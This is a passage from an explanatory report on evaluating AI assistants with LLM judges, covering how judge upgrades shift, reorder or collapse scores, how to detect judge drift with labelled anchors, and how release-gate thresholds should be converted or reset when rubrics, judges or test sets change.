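Zhang and Yang, whose study of judge upgrades came up in the first section, propose a model of what a replacement can change. In this model, a judge assesses an output on several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, adds up the assessments with certain weights, and converts the sum to a number on the scale. For version v of a judge and an output x, the score is

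s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

z(x) lists the assessments, w_v holds the weights, b_v is a constant that makes the judge more lenient or stricter overall, and g_v converts the sum to the scale. A new version can differ in any of w_v, b_v and g_v.

| Kind of change | What moves | Signature | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The constant b | Scores shift, but outputs stay in the same order | Calibrate: convert old scores to new ones |
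| Order | The weights w | Some pairs of outputs swap places | Rescore: grade the old outputs again with the new judge |
| Resolution | The conversion g | Most outputs get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

Calibration can't convert old scores into new ones when the new judge ranks replies differently. Suppose the old judge gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and politeness 0.3, while the new one uses 0.4 and 0.6. A reply rated 9 for accuracy and 5 for politeness scores 7.8 with the old judge, and so does a reply rated 7.8 for both. The new judge gives them 6.6 and 7.8. No conversion can turn a single old score into two different new ones, so the company has to grade the replies again. Zhang and Yang prove that, for a sufficiently varied set of outputs, a conversion that preserves order exists only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones.

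If the new judge gives almost every reply a 7, its scores hardly distinguish good replies from bad ones, and shifting every score by a constant won't help.

### What the upgrades did

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades on 348 machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. Human reviewers had rated each submission's soundness and identified flaws. All the judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so no provider could alter them during the study. The researchers specified their main analyses before collecting each stage's data. They used 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, and the other 300 as a pool for checking the results.

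| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Gap between clean and flawed | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The shifts and gaps are in standard deviations of the scores.

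Qwen's change was mainly a shift in the scale's zero point. A simple conversion, fitted on 40 or more proposals from the pool, typically removed about 80% of the average shift. But even when fitted on the whole pool, a conversion accounted for under 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. That limitation is tolerable for a gate that needs only a total, but not for a team that uses the scores to pick the best proposals.

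The new version of Gemma, Gemma 4, ordered the proposals differently from the old one. It scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower and the strongest third 0.43 higher. These differences largely cancelled out, and the remaining shift in the average could be chance. A company that compared only average scores would conclude that little had changed, although the new judge would give its weak builds much lower scores. Gemma 4 was also the best of the six judges, with a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. Even a better judge can therefore make new scores incomparable with old ones.

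The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals than the old one. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so a gate would block nearly everything if its pass mark were just above that score and release nearly everything if it were just below. The replies otherwise looked normal. The grading script could read all 252 that the researchers checked, and the explanations were specific to each proposal. When asked only to list flaws, the new version listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones, which the old version did not.

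The collapse depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of computer code, the new version used its scale normally, and its most common score accounted for 31% of the results. A team can't use a model's general reputation or its performance on another task to predict whether scores will collapse at its own gate.

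The 59% turnover for Mistral needs some qualification. When most scores are tied, the rule for breaking ties decides most of the top 30%, and a random selection would replace 70% of it on average. The old version was also erratic, and 38% of its own top 30% changed when it scored the pool twice. Zhang and Yang estimated how much of each turnover came from the upgrade by subtracting the average turnover between two runs of the same version. This left 12 percentage points for Qwen, 14 for Mistral and 35 for Gemma, so Gemma, whose average score had moved least, reordered the proposals most. The recount behind these estimates put total turnover at 34% to 52% for the three upgrades, which suggests that the 59% depends partly on the counting method.

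These results don't support a general rule that newer judges are stricter, as teams often expect, or more lenient. Two of the three upgrades were clearly more lenient. Zhang and Yang later tested two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool, while DeepSeek's larger v4 model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its smaller one. The essay audit had found that one Sonnet update raised scores and the next lowered them by 133 points.

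Such shifts don't seem to come from the newer model knowing more about the subject. When the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely changed. Irrelevant facts in the same format changed it at least as much. So a team probably can't restore its old scores by giving the new judge more background, although expert-written notes might work better than the automatically extracted facts used in this test.

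Builds that engineers have tuned to the old judge might also do badly under a new one. Zhang and Yang had a model revise proposals for six rounds using one judge's feedback, then had judges from another family score the results. The proposals improved, and the other judges' scores reflected the improvement. They rated these proposals 0.06 standard deviations higher than ones revised without a judge's feedback, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.30. The test therefore found no sign that the proposals were tailored to one judge, though it would have missed a small effect. Six rounds of mild revision also apply far less pressure than the training runs described earlier.

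### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that a team test a new judge on anchors before using it. The audit takes about 200 calls and asks three questions in order:

1. **Has the judge lost resolution?** If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or the gap between clean and flawed anchors is under 0.30 standard deviations, the team withholds it.
2. **Has the order changed?** If the two versions agree with each other on the ranking less than each agrees with itself on a repeat run, the team rescores old outputs or keeps the old judge.
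3. **Has the origin moved?** If the versions disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of the anchors, the team calibrates.

The researchers had set the numerical limits after seeing much of the data on the first three upgrades, so the GPT and DeepSeek pairs were the first independent tests. The GPT versions disagreed on 12.5% of the anchors and the DeepSeek models on 16.7%, and the audit recommended calibration for both. Zhang and Yang checked the GPT recommendation by rescoring 220 proposals from the pool. The two versions gave different verdicts on 33% of them, and a conversion fitted on the anchors reduced this to 19%. Calibration was a suitable remedy, but the disagreement was much larger than the audit had estimated.

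Neither independent test covered the order question, because the researchers had fixed limits in advance only for the other two. In all four upgrades where they measured repeat runs, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than each agreed with itself. For the GPT pair, the rank correlation was 0.85 between versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of the same version. A team that applied the question literally would rescore after each of these upgrades. That is a reasonable default for a gate, since a company that has kept the conversations from its last few builds can regrade them cheaply.

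The choice of anchors matters more than their number. About 24 were enough for judges that still worked, provided the set included both clean and flawed examples. When the researchers drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws couldn't be used to compare clean and flawed examples. The gap between clean and flawed scores was also unreliable as the only warning of a collapse. It flagged Mistral in just 51% of resampled anchor sets, whereas the share of scores on one value showed the collapse unmistakably. Since Mistral failed on proposals but not on code, the anchors have to come from the team's own task.

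Switching to another model family is usually more disruptive than upgrading within one. Across twelve cross-family pairs, between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed, and pass/fail disagreement reached 59%. Zhang and Yang have not tested the audit on a real cross-family switch, which a company may have to make when its provider retires a model. The company should run the audit early, because it requires verdicts from the old judge, including repeat runs, and nobody can collect those after the shutdown date.

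### Whether newer judges are more accurate

A team might accept the disruption if each upgrade brought the judge closer to human verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang et al., July 2026) tested whether upgrades do this by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four human-labeled datasets.

The only robust gain came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. Moving from one MiniMax release to the next made no significant difference, and accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets where judges compared two answers. No judge was the best on all four datasets. On PandaLM, a broader set, the largest Qwen3 was no more accurate than the smallest.

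Replacing a gate's judge with an equally accurate one can still change the pass rate. Suppose that, on 100 conversations, the new judge passes five good ones that the old judge wrongly failed and five bad ones that the old judge rightly failed. Accuracy is unchanged, but the pass rate rises by 10 points.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often a judge changed its preference when they swapped the order of the two answers. The rate was 32% for the smallest Qwen3 and 14.7% for the newest MiniMax release, so order still affected more accurate judges, but less often. Voting over repeated calls to one judge helped little, because the judge tended to make the same mistakes each time. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

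In another experiment, two judges debated before giving a verdict, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and did not save the replies, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the gain to the debate. The code that reads a judge's replies can also change scores, and a team can check for this only if it keeps the raw replies.

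### Telling a worse product from a changed judge

An audit helps when a team knows its judge is about to change. If a provider changes the model without notice, the team sees only a falling pass rate. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a way to tell whether the product or the judge caused the drop.

The method relies on an anchor set of old outputs that people have labeled. At the start, the team records how far the judge's scores on these outputs differ from the human labels. The judge later regrades anchors at regular intervals, mixed in with new outputs from the product. The anchors never change, so a decline in the product can't affect their scores. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed. The judge need not have been accurate at the start, because the team checks only whether the gap has changed.

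Li tests for a fall in the scores of new outputs and, in parallel, for a rise or fall in the anchors' scores. An alarm from the first test could mean a worse product or a stricter judge, so the method waits for a set number of further outputs, called the guard window. If the anchor test has also raised an alarm by the end of the window, the verdict is "judge". Otherwise it is "system", meaning the product.

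Both tests must stay valid however often the team checks the results. An ordinary test at the 5% level allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it runs. If it ran on 50 weekly builds a year and the results were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 92% of years. Li avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings in a betting game that is fair as long as the judge hasn't changed.

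Suppose the judge contradicted the expert on 10% of the anchors when the company calibrated it. The game starts with a stake of 1. Each time the judge contradicts the expert on a regraded anchor, the stake is multiplied by 2.8, and each time they agree, by 0.8. With an unchanged judge the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the bettor gains nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%, however long the game lasts. If it were higher, somebody could come out ahead on average by stopping at 10, which a fair game rules out. (Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.) The company can therefore check the stake after every anchor and raise an alarm at 10. If the judge starts to contradict the expert on 25% of the anchors, the stake grows by about 9% per anchor and typically reaches 10 after about 26.

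Li's version adjusts the size of the bets to past results. It runs a separate game for each quality and direction, and sets a higher bar to allow for the number of games. He tested it on human-rated chatbot answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset and human-rated summaries from the TL;DR dataset. He simulated 60 runs per condition, each with 1,200 outputs and a change after the first 300. The judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every five outputs.

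To simulate an unannounced version change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On HelpSteer2, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of about 500 outputs, or 100 regraded anchors. On TL;DR, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because a more lenient judge raises scores and the product test checks only for lower scores.

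A stricter judge is a harder case because it can trigger the product test. Li kept the same judge model but prompted it to reserve the top mark for flawless work. In half of the 120 runs on HelpSteer2, only the judge changed; in the other half, the product also got worse. The method correctly identified the change in the judge in 110 runs with a guard window of 300 outputs and in 91 with a window of 50. On TL;DR, where the new prompt lowered scores more, it did so in all 120 runs with the longer window, because a larger change shows up on the anchors sooner.

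Li also tried a common alternative, a statistical test repeated over a rolling window of recent anchors. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. A more carefully tuned conventional test rarely raised false alarms, but it caught the real version change on HelpSteer2 in only 8% of runs.

The method wrongly identifies the product as the cause when the product test raises an alarm too long before the anchor test does. This happened in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs with an artificially stricter judge, when there were only 50 anchors and one was regraded every 20 outputs. A team that tests its product more intensively therefore has to either regrade anchors more often or wait longer before rolling back a build.

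When both tests raise an alarm and the anchor alarm comes before the guard window ends, the method attributes the change to the judge, even if the product has got worse too, so the team has to recalibrate and then test the product again. The method can also report "no change" when the product has got worse. In 60 HelpSteer2 runs where only the product got worse, it detected the decline in 41, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in two. It is also less able to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic, because the anchor test pools all topics.

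The human labels also have to stay valid. If the support company shortens its refund window and updates the rubric, the judge's grades on refund questions will no longer match the old labels, and the anchor test will show a change in the judge even though the standard is what changed. Whenever the company revises the rubric, it has to relabel the affected anchors and restart the test.

### When the choice of judge matters less

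These results seem to contradict the cloud-security study, where the judge model hardly mattered. On six versions of Asgari and colleagues' rubrics, Haiku and Opus each gave the same answers as Sonnet on 97% to 98% of 4,806 checks. One difference is that those checks were mostly yes/no questions about specific content, such as whether a report recommends disabling anonymous access, while Zhang and Yang's judges had to sum up a whole proposal in one number.

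A numeric score depends on how readily the judge awards each mark, and models differ in this. That difference explains why the three Claude judges diverged only when a pass required top marks for three general qualities. Sonnet passed 96% of the reports that had missed a problem when the pass mark was 3, 58% when it was 4 and none when it was 5. Replacing the judge with one that scores everything one point lower has the same effect as raising the pass mark by one.

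Research on rating scales partly supports this explanation. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting broad ratings into specific yes/no criteria improved agreement between raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between models and people depended on the scale and the judge. Agreement was strongest on a 0 to 5 scale and weakest on a 0 to 10 scale.

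*Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024) is evidence against yes/no scales, since most of the models tested were less consistent with themselves on a yes/no scale than on a numerical one. But its judges appear to have used the scale for broad qualities such as helpfulness, where they still had to decide how helpful is helpful enough. Judges probably agree because a check is specific, rather than because it has only two answers.

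The cloud-security judges also came from one company and one generation of models, so they may apply a check in similar ways, whereas Zhang and Yang compared successive versions and three model families. Even with specific checks, some judges are unreliable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested many models on detailed rubrics for research and coding tasks. It found that even advanced models made substantial errors and that weaker ones were very sensitive to prompt wording.

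These results don't show how much a gate's pass rate would change if a team kept its specific checks but replaced the judge with a newer version or another company's model. They also don't show how much of the agreement among the Claude judges came from the checks and how much from the judges' common origin, though both probably contributed. A team that has to change judges can reduce the risk by using specific checks and staying within a model family, but it still needs to regrade its anchors.

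Even a small difference between judges may change a gate's result. With the handwritten checklist, the three Claude judges passed between 96% and 100% of correct reports. That four-point range is small compared with the effect of the rubric, but a build that scores 92% clears a 90% threshold by only two points. If a new judge wrongly answers "no" on an extra 1% of good conversations for each of the support company's four checks, and these mistakes are independent, a build that used to score 92% will average about 88% and usually fail.

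## What a threshold means after the standard gets a new version

Whenever the support company changes its rubric, judge or test conversations, it also has to decide whether 90% is still the right threshold. This decision is easy to overlook because the gate keeps comparing scores with the old number even if no one has reconsidered it.

### Why the number doesn't carry over

A pass rate depends on both the build and how it was measured. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) treats a benchmark score as the result of the model, the benchmark's version, the prompting method, the computing budget, the judge and the date, plus random error. At the support company's gate, a score of 94% likewise depends on the build, the rubric, the judge and the conversations.

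People usually choose a threshold by looking at scores from one such combination. Maiorano set his threshold for task success at 80% because earlier builds had scored about 92% to 95%, which left a margin of 12 to 15 points. If his question bank had been harder, the same reasoning would have led him to a lower threshold.

The earlier experiments with rubrics, judges and test sets showed that a revision can change a build's scores even when the build stays the same. So if a threshold is based on scores from one combination of rubric, judge and test set, the same number can be harder or easier to reach after a revision. Some revisions barely change the scores, so the old number still fits, but a team has to check this.

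The company may have set the 90% threshold as a promise that at most one customer in ten would get a bad reply, rather than deriving it from past scores. That promise still applies when the judge changes, provided the company corrects the pass rate for the judge's errors. But if a new rubric changes what counts as a bad reply, the company has to decide again how many it can accept, because a reply that doesn't offer to follow up is much less serious than one that promises a refund the company doesn't owe.

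### A revision that blocks an unchanged build

Suppose version 2 of the rubric adds two checks: does the reply offer a way to follow up, and does it tell the customer what happens next? The assistant already does both. But for each new check, the judge wrongly answers "no" on 5% of good replies, and these mistakes are independent. If they affect the conversations that used to pass at the same rate, a build that scored 94% under version 1 will average

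0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.848

or 84.8%. That is about 170 of 200 conversations instead of 188, and the threshold is 180. The build's chance of getting through the gate falls from about 99% to about 2%. To average 90% under version 2, a build would have to average 99.7% under version 1.

In a real revision, some of the newly failed replies would deserve to fail because they lack what the new checks require. The expert can count these by reading all the newly failed replies, and there are only about 18 here. If most of the 18 are good, the company should fix the checks before changing the threshold.

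The company has four ways to respond once it has done this:

| Response | Threshold for version 2 | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the number | 90% | None at first | May block builds that used to pass |
| Convert the number | About 81% | Regrading old conversations | Cancels any intended tightening |
| Set a new threshold from human judgment | Depends on the expert's decisions | The expert's time | Imprecise when few builds are borderline |
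| Run both versions | None yet | Twice the judge calls | Somebody must decide which version counts |

Keeping the number makes sense if the company wants a stricter gate or if its builds pass by a wide margin. Maiorano's margin of 12 to 15 points could absorb a moderate revision. However, a build can lose most of such a margin without failing.

A threshold can also lose its meaning when only the products change. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a preprint about a test of knowledge of Taiwan, describes questions chosen so that the models available in August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. About seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on its public list were in that range and 22 were above it, with the best at 91.6%. If the support company chose 90% because good assistants scored about that much, 90% may be a mediocre score after a few model upgrades.

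### Converting the old threshold

Testing organisations convert scores whenever they issue a new form of an exam, a process called equating. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) explains the usual methods. In the simplest design, the same people take both forms. If they average 72 on the old form and 77 on the new one, the new form is five points easier, and mean equating subtracts five points from every score on it. Linear equating also adjusts for a difference in the spread of scores. Equipercentile equating matches scores by rank, so the score that 10% of people exceed on one form corresponds to the score that 10% exceed on the other.

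With people, this design doubles the testing time, and tiredness or practice can affect their scores on the second form. The support company avoids both problems by regrading recorded conversations. Suppose it takes 400 from recent builds, of which 376 passed under version 1, and 339 of those (about 90%) still pass under version 2. A 90% threshold under version 1 then converts to about 81% under version 2, with a 95% interval of about 2.7 points either way. The company needs no expert labels for this conversion.

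If the company has changed the test questions, recorded conversations don't help because no old build has answered the new ones. The company then has to run old builds on the new test set. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) argues that linking tests this way works particularly well for language models, since the same models can answer every part of a test, which is rarely practical with people. But an old build may no longer run if the provider has retired its model.

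In that case, the company can keep some old questions in the new test set. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72% on the old form and group B 77% on the new one. On the 20 questions common to both forms, A gets 65% right and B gets 75%. B therefore seems about ten points stronger but scored only five points higher overall, which suggests that the new form is harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is oversimplified and that a full equating method could reach the opposite conclusion.

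The common questions also have to be representative of the whole test. Suppose half of the test's conversations concern refunds and half orders. A new build is ten points better than the old one on refunds and ten points worse on orders, so the two are equally good overall. If three quarters of the common conversations concern refunds, the new build will look five points better on them. The company would then conclude that its new test set is harder than it really is.

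Kolen also notes that a poor equating can be worse than none. Zhang and Yang found an example when they used 24 anchors to fit a straight-line conversion for the Gemma upgrade. The old judge's scores for the anchors all fell within a two-point range, which was too narrow to determine the slope of the line. On other proposals, the conversion predicted the average change much less accurately than assuming no change.

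Simple conversions are often good enough. *LLM Judges as Raters* used 100 essays with human scores to compare three ways of converting judges' scores to the human scale. The root mean square error was 191 points without conversion, 160 with mean equating, 154 with linear equating and 178 with equipercentile equating, which overfitted the sample. Mean equating with only ten essays reduced the error to 167.

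Conversions based on the scores of whole systems need many systems. METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, replaced version 1.0 of its measurement with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems measured on both. If the new version had changed every measured length by the same factor, the slope of new results against old on a logarithmic scale would be 1. It was 1.21, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a system that scored twice as high as another on the old version would score about 2.3 times as high on the new one. Costa calculates that seven systems are enough to reliably detect a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, but that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31.

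In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues worked with hundreds of models. Their method keeps scores comparable as a test suite grows by estimating the difficulty of certain anchor questions once and holding those estimates fixed. With 100 anchors per dataset, it predicted a model's full score to within 2 to 3 points. But it needed dozens of models with known results to set up, and on one of the two suites it became reliable only with about 100 models.

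The support company has only its own recent builds, which are few and similar, so it should base its conversion on its thousands of individual conversations, including some from clearly better and clearly worse builds. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) points out that an anchor set may poorly measure a model whose ability lies outside the range of the models used to build the set.

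Even an accurate conversion can defeat the purpose of a revision. Suppose the company added the follow-up check because customers had complained, and half of the old replies that passed contained no offer to follow up. A threshold of 90% would convert to about 45%, and the old assistant would pass under the new standard without improving. Kolen says that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty, not content. It therefore suits clarifications, corrections, new judges and new test questions, but not a revision that adds a real requirement.

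A converted threshold also allows for the judge's current mistakes. If someone later fixes the two faulty checks and leaves the threshold at 81%, the company will release builds that would have scored far below 90% under version 1.

### When no conversion exists

Sometimes the new version reverses the ranking of two builds. Suppose build A scores 92% under version 1 and 83% under version 2, while build B scores 89% and 88%. The old gate releases A and blocks B. Any version 2 threshold that releases A, which means 83% or lower, also releases B, so no threshold can reproduce the old decisions.

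The same problem affects individual scores after an upgrade that reorders outputs. For Gemma, every conversion that Zhang and Yang fitted on 40 anchors predicted the new scores less accurately than reusing the old scores did. The company can regrade old builds to see how they compare under the new version, but it still needs another way to decide what score is good enough.

### Setting a new threshold from human judgment

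The company's expert could read 50 conversations from each of eight past builds, without seeing any scores, and say which builds she would release. Suppose she accepts five builds that score between 84% and 90% under version 2 and rejects three that score between 71% and 79%. Any threshold above 79% and up to 84% would match her decisions.

This method can handle a revision that changes what counts as good, because the expert applies the new standard directly. It also works when the revision changes how builds rank, although no threshold will match all her decisions if she accepts a build that scores lower than one she rejects. This example took 400 conversations to place the threshold within a five-point range, and narrowing that range would take more builds near the borderline.

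A second expert might choose differently. In Maiorano's study, two people gave the same verdict on 83% of 60 test cases, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.36. Evidence from real use can help settle such disagreements. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) describes the numbers in his evaluation framework as starting points that teams should adjust to the risk, traffic and failures they see in production.

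### Running both versions

The company could grade every build under both versions for a while to get paired results from current builds before it chooses a threshold. This doubles the number of judge calls, and if the judge has changed, the old one must remain available.

Someone also has to decide in advance whether the old or the new version's verdict counts. Requiring a build to pass both would be too strict, since the unchanged build in the example would pass at most about 2% of the time. The old version should normally govern while the new one is advisory. The section on settled criteria covers when a new version should become binding.

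### Comparing each build with the current release

A relative gate does not require a separate passing score for each version of the standard. The gate releases a build if it is no worse than the current release when both are graded under the same version. If a judge scores everything ten points too low, the error cancels because it affects both builds equally.

The formula for the expected pass rate shows when this works. If the judge has the same error rates on both builds, the difference between their pass rates is

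p_new − p_old = (q0 + q1 − 1)(θ_new − θ_old)

As long as the judge does better than chance, the measured difference has the right sign but is too small. With the strict judge from the earlier example, q0 + q1 − 1 is 0.75, so a real decline of four points is measured as three.

The error doesn't cancel if the judge's severity depends on quality, as it did on some essay sets in *LLM Judges as Raters*. On the ENEM essays, judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them, although sorting the essays by imperfect human scores exaggerates these figures. A judge like this narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad builds, so a decline in quality is harder to see.

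Chance is a larger problem when the tolerance is small. Suppose the gate allows a new build to score up to one point below the current release, or two conversations out of 200. If both builds are truly at 94% and their results are independent, the gate will block the new one about 30% of the time. It will release a build that is truly three points worse about 25% of the time. Testing both builds on the same conversations should reduce these errors, because difficult conversations then affect both scores.

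Small tolerances also add up. If every release is one point worse than the last, a product that starts at 94% will be at 84% after ten releases, even though it passed every comparison. The company can prevent this by also comparing each release with a fixed reference, such as the January release, and allowing a total decline of at most two points. It would need to keep the January release's recorded conversations, and a working copy to run on new test questions if they change.

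A relative gate is also a poor way to introduce a new requirement. If the current release leaves out the follow-up offer in half of its replies, a new build that does the same will pass. A build that promises illegal refunds will also pass if the current release does so equally often. For faults this serious, the company needs an absolute limit as well.

### Which version applies to which build

A build may take days to prepare, and the standard can change in the meantime. The simplest rule is to judge each build by the version in force when its team submits it. That version has to include the rubric, judge, test set and threshold together. Engineers then know what they have to meet, and nobody can choose a version after seeing the result. Commey recommends keeping test cases under version control alongside the prompts, which lets teams look up what applied on a given day.

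A blocked build that comes back with changes should count as a new submission. Otherwise a team could keep an old build open for months to avoid the new standard. With weekly releases, the rule adds little burden, because the new version applies to everything submitted from the next week on.

Build 31 reached 90% under version 1, and that pass stays on record. It still counts under version 2 if the revision leaves the expert's labels unchanged. If the company has added a requirement, it should regrade the release that customers are using now. If that release fails, the company doesn't have to go back to the previous one, which may be worse, but the failure shows what to fix. When the company corrects a check that was failing good replies, it should also retest the builds that the check blocked.

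### Changing the threshold after seeing the result

Suppose a build scores 88.5%, and a manager lowers the threshold from 90% to 88% because the build "is basically fine". If managers always do this for near misses, the real threshold is 88%. With a perfect judge, a build whose true pass rate is 88% would then pass about 55% of the time instead of 23%. If managers lower the threshold as far as each build needs, every build passes, whatever its score.

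The manager may have a good reason, such as a faulty check that the blocked build exposed. But people look harder for faults when they dislike a result. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes this in its own analysis. The planned comparison suggested that the halo effect was larger in LLM judges than in trained people, but a further check, prompted by an independent review, reversed that result. The paper acknowledges that its author might not have run the check if the planned comparison had failed.

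People have little reason to read the builds that pass a gate, so they find overly strict checks more often than overly lenient ones. Over many revisions, the rubric will lose its overly strict checks and keep its overly lenient ones. The company can counter this by reading some passed conversations whenever it reviews failed ones.

Rules can change during a project without spoiling the test if the changes come before the results they affect. Zhang and Yang made 17 amendments to their study plans and documented each one before they saw the results it concerned. The amendments extended the study or added replications, and none redefined a main measure after its result was known. The support company could similarly approve a new threshold at any time, as long as it applies only to ungraded builds.

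The person who approves a change shouldn't be responsible for a build that is waiting to pass. This may be difficult in a small company, but even a colleague from customer support has less reason to favour a particular build than the engineer who wrote it.

### Emergency edits

A strict ban on late changes can also do harm. Suppose a configuration error makes the judge answer "no" to the refund check for every reply, and the gate blocks a build that fixes a fault exposing customers' addresses. Waiting for the next version of the standard would leave the addresses exposed.

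The company can release this build without editing the threshold or the rubric by recording the result as a fail and having an authorised person override it. The records then still show that the build failed, whereas lowering the threshold would record it as a pass. The override should cover only the faulty check on this build, so the build still has to pass the other three checks. Once somebody has repaired the faulty check, the company should test the build again. It should also count its overrides, because if people override the gate every week, it is advisory in practice.

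Sometimes the standard needs an urgent addition, for instance when the company discovers that its assistant promises illegal refunds and no check covers them. There is a good case for applying the new check at once, even to builds already submitted, because delaying a release by mistake is less serious than letting the assistant harm customers. But a check written in a hurry can be faulty. In the cloud-security study, sensible-looking requirements failed nearly every correct report. Trying the new check on a few dozen recorded conversations that the expert considers good takes minutes and would expose a fault of that size.

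These rules are based on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments. A company with few releases or little pressure to pass may need fewer of them.

### A release gate with fixed thresholds and a growing test set

Maiorano provides a rare record of what happens at a real gate when the thresholds stay fixed and the test set changes. The gate's 38 runs covered more than 20 internal releases. The main question bank grew from 59 questions to 86, 88, 106 and finally 133, and a few runs used shorter banks. New questions came from internal use, from earlier failures and from deliberate attempts to break the assistant. He had set the thresholds before the study:

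| Metric | Threshold | Reason given | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 12 to 15 points below earlier results | 91.5–100% |
| Context preservation | At least 90% | Users nearly always notice lost context | 100% |
| Response time (95th percentile) | Under 15 s | Internal testers gave up on slower replies | 8.0–14.6 s |
| Safety | At least 95% | Leaves room for borderline questions | 96–100% |
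| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | Below earlier results of 88–95% | 50–100% |

The two builds rejected for low evidence coverage were the first two tested, when the bank still had 59 questions. The gate never stopped a build on any of the larger banks. Maiorano recalculated the decisions without the evidence metric and found that both builds would have passed. This shows that the metric was useful. He also takes it as confirmation that the threshold is in the right place, but any threshold between 72% and 85% would have led to the same 38 decisions, because evidence coverage was at least 86% in every other run.

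His run-by-run results support his view that harder questions lowered the task success rate. The rate fell after each of the four expansions of the main bank, from 100% to 94.2%, from 98.8% to 95.5%, from 100% to 93.4% and from 99.1% to 95.5%. It later recovered to at least 98.5% each time, which would not happen if the assistant were steadily getting worse.

New questions can't explain all the changes in score, though. When the bank grew from 86 to 88 questions, the assistant failed three more questions, though only two were new, and scores on the same bank of 106 questions varied between 91.5% and 100%. The recoveries are also ambiguous, because engineers may have improved the assistant or merely fitted it to the new questions.

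Response time came closest to causing a wrongful block. It rose over the study, and in the last five runs it was between 13.8 and 14.6 seconds, just under the limit of 15. Maiorano attributes the rise to the larger bank and its more complex questions. If he is right, adding a few difficult questions could have made the gate block a build that was no slower than before on the same requests.

An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the same 60 test cases as Maiorano's two human evaluators and agreed with the gate on 63% of them (kappa 0.13). He attributes the disagreement to the gate and the judge measuring different things, since the judge saw only the text of the replies. The judge accepted nine of the 16 replies the gate had failed for slowness, and all four the gate had failed for faults in routing or in reading the metrics.

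This accounts for 13 of the 22 disagreements. The other nine are among the 40 replies that passed the gate, and the judge rejected them for their content. Maiorano sensibly treats these nine as a reason to use both kinds of test, but they also suggest that the gate's own figures were too high. If the judge was right about them and the 40 replies were typical of those that passed, the assistant's real success rate was around 77%, below the 80% threshold. That estimate is rough because the sample is small and the judge may be unreliable. The judge agreed with one human evaluator on 80% of cases (kappa 0.44) and with the other on 73% (kappa 0.15).

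The kappa of 0.13 therefore describes verdicts on single replies, and the study doesn't show whether the judge would have released different builds. It also can't show how often the gate was wrong about a build, because nobody independently established which builds were good. Maiorano reports that no passing build led to a rollback in a later run, but the later verdicts came from the same gate, and the assistant had no outside customers yet.

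One team's experience can show that a quality gate on a changing standard is practical, and that fixed thresholds can remain usable as the test set grows if most of them are well below the usual scores. Whether 80% or 95% would suit another product can't be determined from one team's results. The original 59 questions took about four minutes to run, so a team in the same position could rerun them with every build to check whether a lower score came from harder tests or a worse assistant.

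## Release decisions at AI developers whose tests and safety thresholds were revised in use

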